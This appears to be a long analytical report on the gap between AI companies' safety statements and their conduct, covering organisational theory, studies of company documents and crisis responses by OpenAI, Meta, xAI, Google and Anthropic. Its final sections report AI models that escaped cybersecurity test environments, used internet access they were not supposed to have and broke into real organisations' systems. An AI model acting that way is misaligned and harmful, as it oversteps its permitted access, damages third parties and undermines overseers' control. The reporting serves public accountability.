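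Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) also concluded that a gap between policy and practice can arise without managers intending it. After 169 interviews with company executives, they described this decoupling as a possible result of trying to learn while outside groups make inconsistent and fast-changing demands. The interviews can't rule out intent, because executives have a reason to describe a gap as unintended. But they do suggest a believable way for a company to end up with a policy it doesn't follow without anyone planning it.

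AI companies fit this theory only in part. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in an industry to have similar formal structures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, though companies would also copy a policy because it was good. Anthropic publicly admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which doesn't look like avoiding inspection, although such a short delay is easy to admit.

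Nils Brunsson argued in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) that an organisation facing conflicting demands can meet one with what it says, another with what it decides and a third with what it produces. Brunsson called this hypocrisy, and thought organisations under such pressure should be expected to practise it.

The main example is a Swedish city with money for one large project. Before an election, its leading politicians drew up a list of 44 investments with a school at the top, and campaigned on building the school as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they made a new list with the school second to last. The budget a month later omitted the school and included four other projects. The next year the city carried out one of these, a new town hall. By then, supporters of many projects had seen them mentioned in a speech, put on a list or included in the budget.

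A company's statements can differ from its actions without anyone being a hypocrite, because different departments can produce the talk, the decisions and the products. In an AI company, the people who write to worried parents rarely set the launch date, and each group may mean what it says.

Brunsson also suggested that talking in one direction makes it easier to act in the opposite one. For instance, the most extensive nationalisation of Swedish industry came under a liberal government in the late 1970s, after 44 years of socialist rule. If the same applies to AI companies, safety talk would help them move faster by calming people who would otherwise object. This is a stronger and more worrying claim than decoupling. But it comes from research on Swedish municipalities, which can't choose their public, and Brunsson noted that companies can often look for a market with more consistent demands.

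### Ideals that others can enforce

A rival theory holds that a gap between words and conduct can be useful. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) wrote about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the work that companies do, or say they do, for society and the environment. They argued that differences between words and action "are not necessarily a bad thing", because announcing an ideal can stimulate improvement even if the company doesn't fully live up to it.

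A company that declares an ideal gives its employees and critics a standard to hold it to. An engineer who wants more time for testing can quote the chief executive in a meeting, and a journalist can quote the same sentence when reporting an accident. If the company had said only what it already practised, neither would have anything to quote. The theory doesn't depend on the company being sincere. A follow-up paper, *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2019), sets aside the spokesperson's state of mind as hard to establish and irrelevant to whether a statement succeeds.

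The follow-up is also more cautious about results. Christensen and colleagues wrote that earlier work in their field had neglected the "journey from talk to action", which is uncertain and depends on how other people respond to the words. They class CSR talk as commissive, meaning that it commits the speaker to future action, as a promise does. "Safety is our highest priority" is a poor example of that type, since such a vague ideal leaves little to enforce.

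Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* summarises research by Lisa Koep, who interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. Koep found that public statements triggered action inside companies and made them answerable to outsiders, and one executive called such statements a "commitment device". However, the interviewees' job is to run these programmes, so they have reason to believe that announcing them does some good.

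*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes a company whose rhetoric at first attracts its employees' attention and scrutiny. If the company keeps repeating the same lines while its practice contradicts them, tensions build and employees disengage. The article argues that the company must switch to "agonistic" rhetoric, meaning rhetoric open to dispute, to avoid this.

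Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 could illustrate either outcome. Leike publicly held the company to the importance it claimed to give safety, and its two top executives felt they had to answer, which is how an enforceable ideal should work. But much of their answer was further assurance, and Leike was leaving the company.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each theory implies something that an outsider could look for.

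| Explanation | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk between parties with opposed interests | Careful and careless firms issue the same assurances, which don't predict later conduct | Assurances predict conduct better than a firm's past record does |
| Decoupling | Firms' policies look alike while their practices differ, and firms limit inspection | Inspectors with free access find that staff follow the policy |
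| Organised hypocrisy | Safety talk increases as a company speeds up, and criticism then eases | Safety talk and safety work rise and fall together |
| Aspirational talk | Staff or critics invoke a statement, and the company then changes something it would otherwise have left alone | Years pass without such a change, or staff who invoke the statement lose influence |

The decoupling, hypocrisy and aspiration explanations all predict a gap between a company's words and its conduct, so finding one on a single day does little to show which explanation is right. They differ in what they predict will happen next. Testing them therefore requires a dated record of when the company made the statement, who used it afterwards, and what changed. The hardest part is estimating what the company would have done without the statement.

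The weakness of aspirational talk as a theory is that its defenders can always say the improvement is still to come, so anyone who relies on it should state in advance how long they will wait. Different explanations can also be true of the same company at different times. For example, a company may write a slogan to calm regulators, and three years later a new head of safety may use it to argue for improvements.

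### The dispute over ethics washing and safetywashing

People who accuse a company of ethics washing or safetywashing have usually decided that hypocrisy explains its statements. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, details the accusation in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, an article in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021): companies hire philosophers who have little power over policy, choose staff who won't question the business, and pay for research on "fair" algorithms while cutting work on whether anyone should use those algorithms at all.

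Bietti objects to these practices for three reasons. They do little good, because the company pays for the ethical work and can overrule it. They also lack the value of real moral inquiry, which has to be free to question what an employer wants. Finally, even a useful ethics body can narrow public debate. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, rules on disputed posts, but Bietti thinks it distracts from the algorithms that choose what users see.

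In one of Bietti's examples, IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft soon made similar announcements. Bietti attributes the change to political pressure after the death of George Floyd in Minneapolis, not to the companies' internal ethics processes. The example counts against in-house ethics bodies. It doesn't refute the theory of aspirational talk, in which much of the pressure on companies comes from outside critics, though Bietti doesn't say whether the critics used the companies' own published principles against them.

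The article also argues against what Bietti calls "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. Bietti disagrees with critics who treat ethics and law as alternatives, because people need moral argument to decide which laws to pass and how to interpret them. Even accusing a company of ethics washing is a moral claim. Bietti still criticises the companies, concluding that many of their internal efforts "largely remain a façade".

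*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) classifies misleading claims about AI. Its example of "ethics/trustwashing" is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. This gives the accusation a test that outsiders can often apply. But the test catches only the crudest cases, because a company can have a policy and a board and give neither any influence. Google would have passed the part about boards for about a week in 2019, between announcing an outside advisory council on AI and withdrawing it after 2,556 of its workers had signed a petition against one of the members.

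As the word "safetywashing" spread, forum users raised a different objection, that people could use it to attack researchers they disagree with. Anyone with the data can compare a company's environmental claims with its carbon emissions, and researchers have measured cheap talk in climate reports, but AI safety has no agreed measure of that kind. One researcher may think that the main task is to make today's chatbots less biased, while another thinks this has almost nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe. The second could then accuse the first of safetywashing over a scientific disagreement.

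The objection is sound when critics say that a company's whole approach isn't "really" about safety, but it has less force against narrower charges. A critic doesn't need a measure of safety to show that a company promised a report and never published it, or praised its safety team in public while ignoring its advice. The work by Ren and colleagues on safety tests that mostly track general capability also provides a measure for one type of claim. Vaintrob, whose 2023 post warned about safetywashing, suggested using more specific terms, such as "existential safety" for work on preventing human extinction. That would help because it is easier to show that a claim is false when the company has to say which danger it is reducing.

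### Warnings as advertising and regulation as a barrier

Critics suspect that companies make reassuring statements to cover risky conduct, but they also distrust executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. They see these warnings as advertising, since a product that might threaten humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors want a share of powerful products.

The idea is plausible up to a point, but OpenAI's early history doesn't fit it well. In the introduction to the same collection on tech ethics, Ben Green writes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman created OpenAI in 2015 to reduce the "existential threat" from AI. ChatGPT came out seven years later, so the warning can't have begun as publicity for it. But Green adds that OpenAI had more than $1 billion in donations from technology executives and companies, so even then talk of danger was compatible with raising money.

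Unlike ordinary advertising, a warning also gives officials a reason to restrict the product and gives opponents something to quote after an accident. If executives were only advertising, they would probably warn investors and customers loudly and play down the danger in front of anyone who might regulate them. A self-interested warning can still be true. Researchers who have no AI products to sell have given similar warnings, and their arguments are no weaker when a chief executive repeats them.

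The second suspicion is about calls for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's.

The charge has some basis. Testing and paperwork cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they take up a larger share of the small developer's budget. Established companies also have the staff to advise officials on writing the rules, and may steer the rules towards what those companies already do.

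Some laws would not fit this pattern neatly. Suppose a law applied only to the companies that build the most advanced models, and made each wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would have to obey it, while a start-up that builds on other companies' models mostly would not. The waiting period would bind whichever company had just made the biggest advance, which would give its rivals time to catch up. It could still hurt a newcomer that was about to overtake everyone, and the details of the law might favour Anthropic in ways an outline doesn't show.

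Large companies can gain from weak rules as well as strong ones, so whether a company benefits from a rule is a poor guide to its motives. Bietti argues that self-regulation "ends up favoring incumbents" because it keeps public debate on small adjustments to the existing business. Some critics therefore accuse AI companies of talking about ethics to avoid regulation, while others accuse them of talking about danger to bring it about. Both could be right about different companies, or about one company that opposes strict rules and welcomes mild ones. But a critic who treats both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of bad faith has a theory that no evidence could count against. Better evidence would be whether a company supports the version of a bill that would cost it more than its competitors, and whether its lobbyists ask in private for what it supports in public.

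## What studies of AI companies' published documents found

Since 2025 several research teams have studied large sets of AI companies' public documents, some by close reading and others by counting words. Most of the documents are routine, such as blog posts, policies and annual reports, so they show how companies talk about safety when they aren't responding to a particular accident.

### Shared responsibility, unclear accountability

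De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. For each company they collected the top 25 Google results, leaving out duplicates, marketing and anything outsiders had written. They finished collecting in July 2025. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates on matters such as new policies and committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and nine were help or research pages.

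The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a way of reading that asks how language gives some people power or makes their power seem natural. They worked in three steps:

1. They labelled what each passage was about, with codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". One researcher drafted the codes and revised them with a second. After both had tried them out on small batches of documents, the first researcher applied the final list to everything.
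2. They labelled how the companies worded each passage, with codes such as "Metaphors" and "Cautious Innovation".
3. They compared the labels across documents, looking for shared assumptions, omissions and other possible interpretations of what the companies had written.

The main finding is that the companies describe responsibility for the future as shared with users and governments, but leave unclear who answers for harm that has already happened. Anthropic wrote, "We know we can't do this work alone". Google wrote that "getting AI right requires a collective effort", and its policy on prohibited uses places some of the duty on users.

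Sharing responsibility becomes a problem when nobody's part is defined. It isn't evasive in itself, since someone who uses a chatbot to write scam emails deserves much of the blame, and governments make the laws.

The paper's best evidence comes from a single Google document on AI governance. In it, Google wrote that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but it also urged governments to be cautious about new liability rules, since "the wrong frameworks might place unfair blame". Google accepted responsibility for preventing harm more readily than it accepted new rules on who pays when prevention fails. It wanted existing contract and tort law to keep governing liability unless there was evidence that those laws had failed.

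Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, found a similar gap in a different group of companies. They checked whether the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI (the maker of Grok) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek named anyone on the staff, in management or on the board who was accountable for responsible AI. None of the four did. OpenAI does publish the members of its board's Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic, which was not in this sample, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. But these people oversee procedures, and a parent would still not know who was accountable if their child was harmed.

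De and colleagues do not report how many of the 75 documents fit the pattern, so readers can't tell whether it is nearly universal or merely common. Some of the results are also unsurprising, because a search for "responsibility" and "accountability" will find pages about those topics, and it can't show that companies talk about little else. The search terms do less to explain the main finding, because they should have turned up any page on which a company said plainly who is responsible for harm.

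### Claims to authority, and comparisons with aircraft and reactors

The same 75 documents contain several arguments that AI companies are the right organizations to manage AI's dangers. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address the technology's effect on society. On that view, building powerful AI qualifies a company to oversee it. OpenAI also published the names of the experts who advise its safety committee, including retired US Army general Paul Nakasone.

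In Anthropic's announcement of a new member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a trustee gives the standard assurance, saying that conversations with the company's leaders had made clear "that Anthropic takes these challenges seriously". Readers may trust this more than the same statement from a press office. The trustee had met the leaders, but also belongs to a body that helps govern the company.

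Companies also compare AI with older dangerous technologies. Anthropic wrote that "nuclear power stations have continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections", and that new aircraft go through extensive flight tests. Google suggested airline maintenance as a model for documenting safety checks. It also cited the Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed how to handle the risks of genetic engineering, and the Outer Space Treaty. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make AI look dangerous but manageable, and present the companies as the natural choice to manage it.

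Critics can also use the comparisons against the companies. A public regulator can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor even if the manufacturer is satisfied with its own tests. They could quote Anthropic's sentence and ask who has that power over a chatbot. Anthropic may have intended this, because the sentence comes from an argument that any industry capable of harm needs evaluations.

Google wrote that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, works best in "the vast majority of instances", but that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving them to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues think this exception strengthens Google's claim to control everything else. The text also supports a more sympathetic reading, that Google was admitting a limit to its authority.

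OpenAI's statements about uncertainty raise the same difficulty. The company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and used this to justify releasing products gradually and learning from how people use them. De and colleagues observe that stressing unpredictability leaves room for failure, but OpenAI's statement is also true. A company can emphasise a fact because it is convenient, and a close reading can show that the emphasis is convenient but not why the company chose it.

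### Counting words at OpenAI

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, three researchers at the University of Illinois collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics", "ethical" or a related word. Eleven of the 16 contained such a word only once, and none contained more than three uses. The article with the most uses announced that OpenAI had hired a compliance chief, Scott Schools, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics".

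The researchers also counted groups of related words by year. "Safe", for example, includes "safety" and "safely".

| Word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In 2024 the count was 687 for "safe" and 7 for "ethics", but the two rows may not count the same thing. The "safe" row clearly counts mentions. The "ethics" row adds up to 16 over all the years, which is the number of articles that contain an ethics word. Five of those articles have more than one mention, so the row may count articles, or only some forms of the word. Either way, ethics words were much rarer than "safe". Eleven articles had one mention and five had at most three, which makes no more than 26 mentions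 in a decade, against 1,688 for "safe".

Changes over time are harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have published more in 2024 than in 2022, and its yearly counts are not adjusted for this. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, shows how much such an adjustment can matter. The number of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643, but the researchers also had more reports to search in 2025, and the share rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8 to 41.2 per cent. OpenAI's 2025 counts also cover only part of the year. At the same pace, the count for "safe" would have reached about 550 by December, a fall of a fifth from 2024, whereas the table seems to show a fall of more than half.

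Comparing two words within one year avoids the problem, because both counts come from the same amount of text. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe" (57 times against 64). In 2024 it used "safe" 17 times as often as "alignment". More publishing can't explain that change, so OpenAI's vocabulary did shift from a technical term towards one that any reader knows.

Some of the counts include technical uses of the words. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, when OpenAI mostly used it to mean a rule by which a program chooses its actions. Mentions of "safe" rose in 2019 partly because of Safety Gym, a set of test environments for such programs. The researchers discovered both by looking at the neighbouring words, which a plain count leaves out.

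The researchers also reviewed 180 research publications that OpenAI staff had written or co-written, and found an ethics word in 31 of them (17.2 per cent). Thirty of those 31 were available through OpenAI's site, and the study adds them to its 424 web articles, so these 30 were selected because they contain an ethics word. The researchers infer that OpenAI talks about ethics more to academics than to the public. Some of the difference may come from outside co-authors, who helped write two of the three publications that mention ethics most often.

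Length could account for the rest. Research papers are usually much longer than news posts, and a longer text is more likely to include any given word. If a publication were as long as five web articles, and each fifth had the same 3.8 per cent chance of containing an ethics word, the chance that the whole publication contained one would be 1 − 0.962⁵, or 17.6 per cent. That is almost exactly what the researchers found. They don't give the average lengths, so this is only a possibility, but the two percentages alone can't show that OpenAI adjusts its language to its audience.

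### Changing the labels on old posts

OpenAI's article tags only loosely match the text of the articles. In July 2025, 52 research articles had the tag "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used an ethics word in the body. Three of the 38 news articles with the tag "Safety" used an ethics word in the body.

OpenAI has also changed tags after publication. A copy saved in the Internet Archive shows that OpenAI filed *Planning for AGI and beyond* under "Safety & Alignment" when it published the post in 2023. By the time of the study, the post appeared under "Safety" alone. The researchers treat this as a way of signalling how OpenAI wants people to see its work. The change fits the decline of "alignment" relative to "safe", but it is one example from a spot check, and a web team could have merged the two categories just to simplify a menu.

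The example is more useful as a warning about research methods. A company can retag, edit or delete old posts, so its current website may not show what it said in 2019. Researchers need a copy saved that year.

The researchers conclude that they found "significant ethics washing". This goes beyond their evidence, because the charge concerns conduct as well as language, and they did not examine OpenAI's conduct. The charge is also odd because OpenAI almost never uses the word "ethics". They did show that OpenAI presents the dangers of AI mainly as questions of safety and risk. They worry that this framing favours technical staff over people who would raise questions of justice, and that concern is reasonable whether or not OpenAI is sincere.

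### Differences between companies and audiences

Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis of official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026. Of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, five related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

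The article came out in June, a week after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to cause the ban with its warnings. If they are right, the warnings harmed Anthropic, but that would be evidence of real concern only if Anthropic had expected the harm and a less worried company would have kept quiet. The word list is also broad, since companies can use the same words to warn of a danger, complain about a restriction or sell a security product. The eightfold difference shows that the two companies stressed different things in public, but not which of them took more care.

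In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 documents from 200 large listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They chose the 100 largest companies in the world by market value and 100 at random from the next 900. A language model classified the passages and people checked the results. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

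Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate. Only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who design or use it. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might push developers to release unsafe systems, although AI experts the researchers had surveyed rated this among the most severe risks.

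Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report the risks that threaten their own finances and neglect those that would harm everyone else. Their results fit that explanation but don't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock market. At least one AI company does discuss such risks. De and colleagues collected a passage in which Anthropic discusses AI models that express "a stated desire for power".

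*Unmitigated?* also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some measure to address AI risk. The researchers had planned to match each measure to the risk it was meant to reduce, but gave up because companies so rarely provided enough detail. Without knowing which risk a measure is meant to reduce, readers can't judge whether it is adequate, even if they can confirm that it exists.

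Aaronson and Moreno tried to compare companies by counting 24 terms in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They found 391 uses in about 97,900 words, or 0.4 per cent (the paper misprints this as .004 per cent). Nearly half were forms of "safety", and "human rights" did not appear at all. Their method is too crude to rank the companies. It counted "responsiveness" as a form of "responsible" and "account" as a form of "accountability". More than half of DeepSeek's 65 hits were for "open", which has many uses unrelated to responsibility. Technical reports are also an odd source of evidence about a company's values, as Aaronson and Moreno partly concede.

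*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines the annual reports that companies listed in the United States must file with the regulator. Broad, standard wording was common in these reports too, but it expressed doubt rather than the confidence found on company websites. Meta, for example, wrote that "there can be no assurance" that using AI would improve its products or benefit its business. Neither kind of wording gives readers much that they could check. A few companies were more specific. Cognizant, a technology services firm, wrote that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could be costly and could reduce its profit margins. That is more informative than "highest priority", because the company says what safety work might cost it.

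Social media posts are a less polished record. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) studied how people in the industry talked about AI around the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI fired and rehired Altman. They gathered about 1,900 LinkedIn posts and about 1,700 posts on X from organisations that work on AI research, safety, ethics or justice. On LinkedIn they found talk of existential risk, praise for Altman as a lone genius, and "regulatory ambivalence", their term for acknowledging regulation while also resisting it. Many kinds of people post on LinkedIn, so these findings describe the mood around AI companies better than they describe any company's official position.

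### Why documents reveal little about sincerity

Word counts are easy to repeat and can reveal changes that no single reader would notice. They can't detect an omission unless someone decides in advance what to look for. Close reading can find omissions, such as the missing explanation of who is accountable for harm, but readers may interpret the same passage differently. De and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations depend on the reader and that their results do not generalise.

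Close reading can also make almost any document fit the theory. *Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* (2026), a master's thesis at Charles University, analyses 143 texts from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It argues that the companies adopt critics' language about risk but leave out the parts that would threaten their position. This agrees with De and colleagues and may well be right. But if both ignoring a criticism and repeating it count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what a company could write that would count against it.

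Researchers could guard against this by stating beforehand what evidence would count against their conclusions, such as a page on which a company accepts legal liability for a specified type of harm. They could also apply the same codes to documents from drug makers or airlines. If those companies divide responsibility in the same way, the pattern is a feature of corporate writing in general and is weak evidence about AI companies in particular.

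The wording of a single page would not show whether a company means its safety assurances. Readers can detect insincerity when a company makes incompatible claims to different audiences, for instance by telling the public that it has fixed a fault and telling investors that it hasn't. This check seldom works on safety assurances, because "We take safety seriously" is compatible with nearly anything else a company might write, including a warning to investors that its safety measures may fail.

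## What companies said after incidents and what followed

After an accident or a public accusation, a company has to speak quickly and has more reason than usual to defend itself. Crisis communication researchers sort organisations' statements in these situations into types called response strategies.

*Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (1995), by the communication scholar William Benoit, is the main statement of image repair theory and lists the ways an organisation can respond to an accusation. Benoit argues that an accusation hurts an organisation's reputation only if people believe both that something offensive happened and that the organisation was responsible. The organisation can therefore deny the act or blame somebody else. It can admit the act but evade responsibility, for example by pleading that it lacked information. It can make the act look less offensive by playing down the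 harm, comparing the act with something worse (differentiation) or recalling its own good qualities (bolstering). It can also promise to repair the damage and prevent a repeat, or apologise. "We take safety seriously" is an example of bolstering, while commitments mostly fall under promises of repair.

In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007), W. Timothy Coombs explained situational crisis communication theory, which groups replies to a crisis into denying it, playing it down, making amends, and recalling a good record. Coombs advised organisations to choose a reply according to how much the public blames them. People blame an organisation least when it is a victim itself, as in a natural disaster, somewhat more for an accident with a technical cause, and most for human error or misconduct that it could have prevented. A history of similar crises increases the blame.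 Denial suits a false rumour, playing down suits an accident, and preventable harm calls for compensation or an apology. Recalling a good record should only supplement the other replies. Coombs wanted organisations first to tell people how to protect themselves, express sympathy, and explain what they were doing to prevent a repeat.

Coombs's advice is about protecting a reputation, so a reply can follow it fully and still be false or fail to help a victim. The level of blame can also change, and a company that describes a mistake as "technical" is trying to move it from the most blameworthy group to the middle one. Experiments can test whether audiences respond as Coombs expected.

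Five cases from 2024 to 2026 show AI companies using these strategies. All five made international news, and incidents that never became public are missing, so the cases can't show how companies usually respond. They also can't establish that a statement caused what followed, because the companies were also under pressure from lawsuits, officials and reporters. They can refute sweeping claims, such as that companies never act after giving an assurance. Where a company made several dated statements, they also show how its account changed.

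### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Altman and Brockman's reply to Jan Leike in May 2024 was mostly bolstering. In the full text, which Neowin reprinted, they recalled that OpenAI had called for international governance of AI "before such calls were popular" and said its teams had worked hard to release GPT-4 "in a safe way". They listed things the company would need, including "rigorous testing" and "world-class security", but gave no date or measure for any of them. They did not mention computing power, which Leike had complained the safety team sometimes struggled to get.

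How well this response fits Coombs's rule depends on whose account one believes. Reminding people of past work was reasonable if the dispute was an honest disagreement about strategy. But if management had put products first, as Leike charged, the problem was preventable and the reminder was much too little.

On the same day, Altman responded differently to another complaint. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman wrote "this is on me" and promised to fix the paperwork, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it had released them from those terms. Anyone with a copy of the agreement could quote the clause, and OpenAI could fix it by sending a letter, whereas Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities, which are harder to fix and easier to discuss only in general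 terms.

Ten days after the note, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Altman left the committee that September, when it became an independent oversight body of the board. Altman and Brockman had not announced either step in their note.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company said it was deeply saddened and admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions". This concession identified a fault that researchers could test for. Bret Taylor's statement to the press ten days later made no comparable concession. O'Brien and Beaty reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." Taylor expressed sympathy but neither accepted nor disputed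 their claim. Coombs recommends at least sympathy in any crisis, and the fullest response in the group of crises that includes a death that safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI launched the promised parental controls on 29 September, within its one-month deadline. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, the company disputed that ChatGPT had caused the death and pointed to the teenager's "misuse" of it. This didn't contradict the condolences, because Taylor had never accepted fault.

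The two attorneys general allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. One condition requires the directors of the new for-profit company to consider only its mission, not its shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is close to a version of "safety is our highest priority" that officials can enforce. Taylor's statement may have had nothing to do with this condition, because the officials had been reviewing the company's plans for months and already had the power to block them.

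### Meta's chatbots and xAI's image generator

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that internal guidelines at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples in question were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. This denial was strange, because Reuters had also reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, which would normally make them policy.

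Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other companies about chatbots and children. According to O'Brien and Beaty, Meta declined to comment on the letter but had recently introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teenagers. In October, Meta promised parents more control over its "AI characters", chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

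xAI began with an attack on its accusers. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were getting xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI sent an automatic reply: "Legacy Media Lies". X, which belongs to the same company, then warned that it would punish anyone who used Grok to make illegal content. This shifted the blame to users. Some news outlets meanwhile quoted an apology that Grok had generated because a user asked for one. Nobody at xAI had made it, so it committed the company to nothing.

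On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them but left the function in place. On 14 January it announced a technical block, for all users, on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said it remained "committed to making X a safe platform for everyone". By the end of the month the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission had opened investigations.

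The block was specific enough for outsiders to test. Reuters did so and reported in early February that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures, but that the chatbot itself still often made them, even when reporters told it that the person shown had not consented.

### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own. All three had used tests from an outside firm, Irregular, and their models had internet access they were not supposed to have. Some models broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete an exercise.

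Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, before any outsider had exposed the problem. It had begun searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic shared the blame with Irregular, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It played down the models' part by calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in how the models behaved. It also compared itself with OpenAI, whose models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection that someone had left open. Benoit calls this strategy differentiation. In the same passage, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report.

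Meta commented on 5 August, after a report by the technology news site The Information. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and saying that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies". Coombs counts blaming an outsider as a form of denial, although here the outsider seems to have made a mistake. The comparison with other companies makes Meta's case look like part of an industry problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Meta told Fortune it "will issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts". This commits Meta to publishing something but sets no deadline.

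Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this when the AI Incident Database recorded the case. On 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta a letter with 18 questions and asked for answers by 7 September (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a timeline with exact times, the instructions Meta had given the model, and the name of any federal agency the company had notified. She also asked whether staff had watched the test as it ran, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before.

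Google confirmed its three incidents from May on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, called the safe development of powerful models "critical" and said "we invest deeply in this area", according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. She also said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its partner to change the partner's testing. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant companies in late July. If that included Google, about seven weeks passed before the public heard.

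### A press line and an incident report

Anthropic published two follow-ups on its incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's repairs, and a long alignment assessment published in September examines why the models behaved as they did. The table compares the two short statements, as news organisations reported them, with Anthropic's first and last accounts.

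| | Meta, 5 August | Google, 18 September | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Press report | Press report | Own search after OpenAI's disclosure | Further search and analysis |
| Cause given | Irregular's misconfiguration | Partner's testing, by implication | Misunderstanding with Irregular, poor monitoring | Misconfiguration and misaligned models |
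| Fault admitted | None reported | None reported | Weak checks and monitoring | Also gaps in safety testing and a training mistake |
| Measures | Investigation | Notices sent, partner's process changed | Tests stopped, more monitoring planned | New tests and monitors, rules for partners |
| Evidence released | None reported | None reported | None yet, one transcript promised | One transcript |
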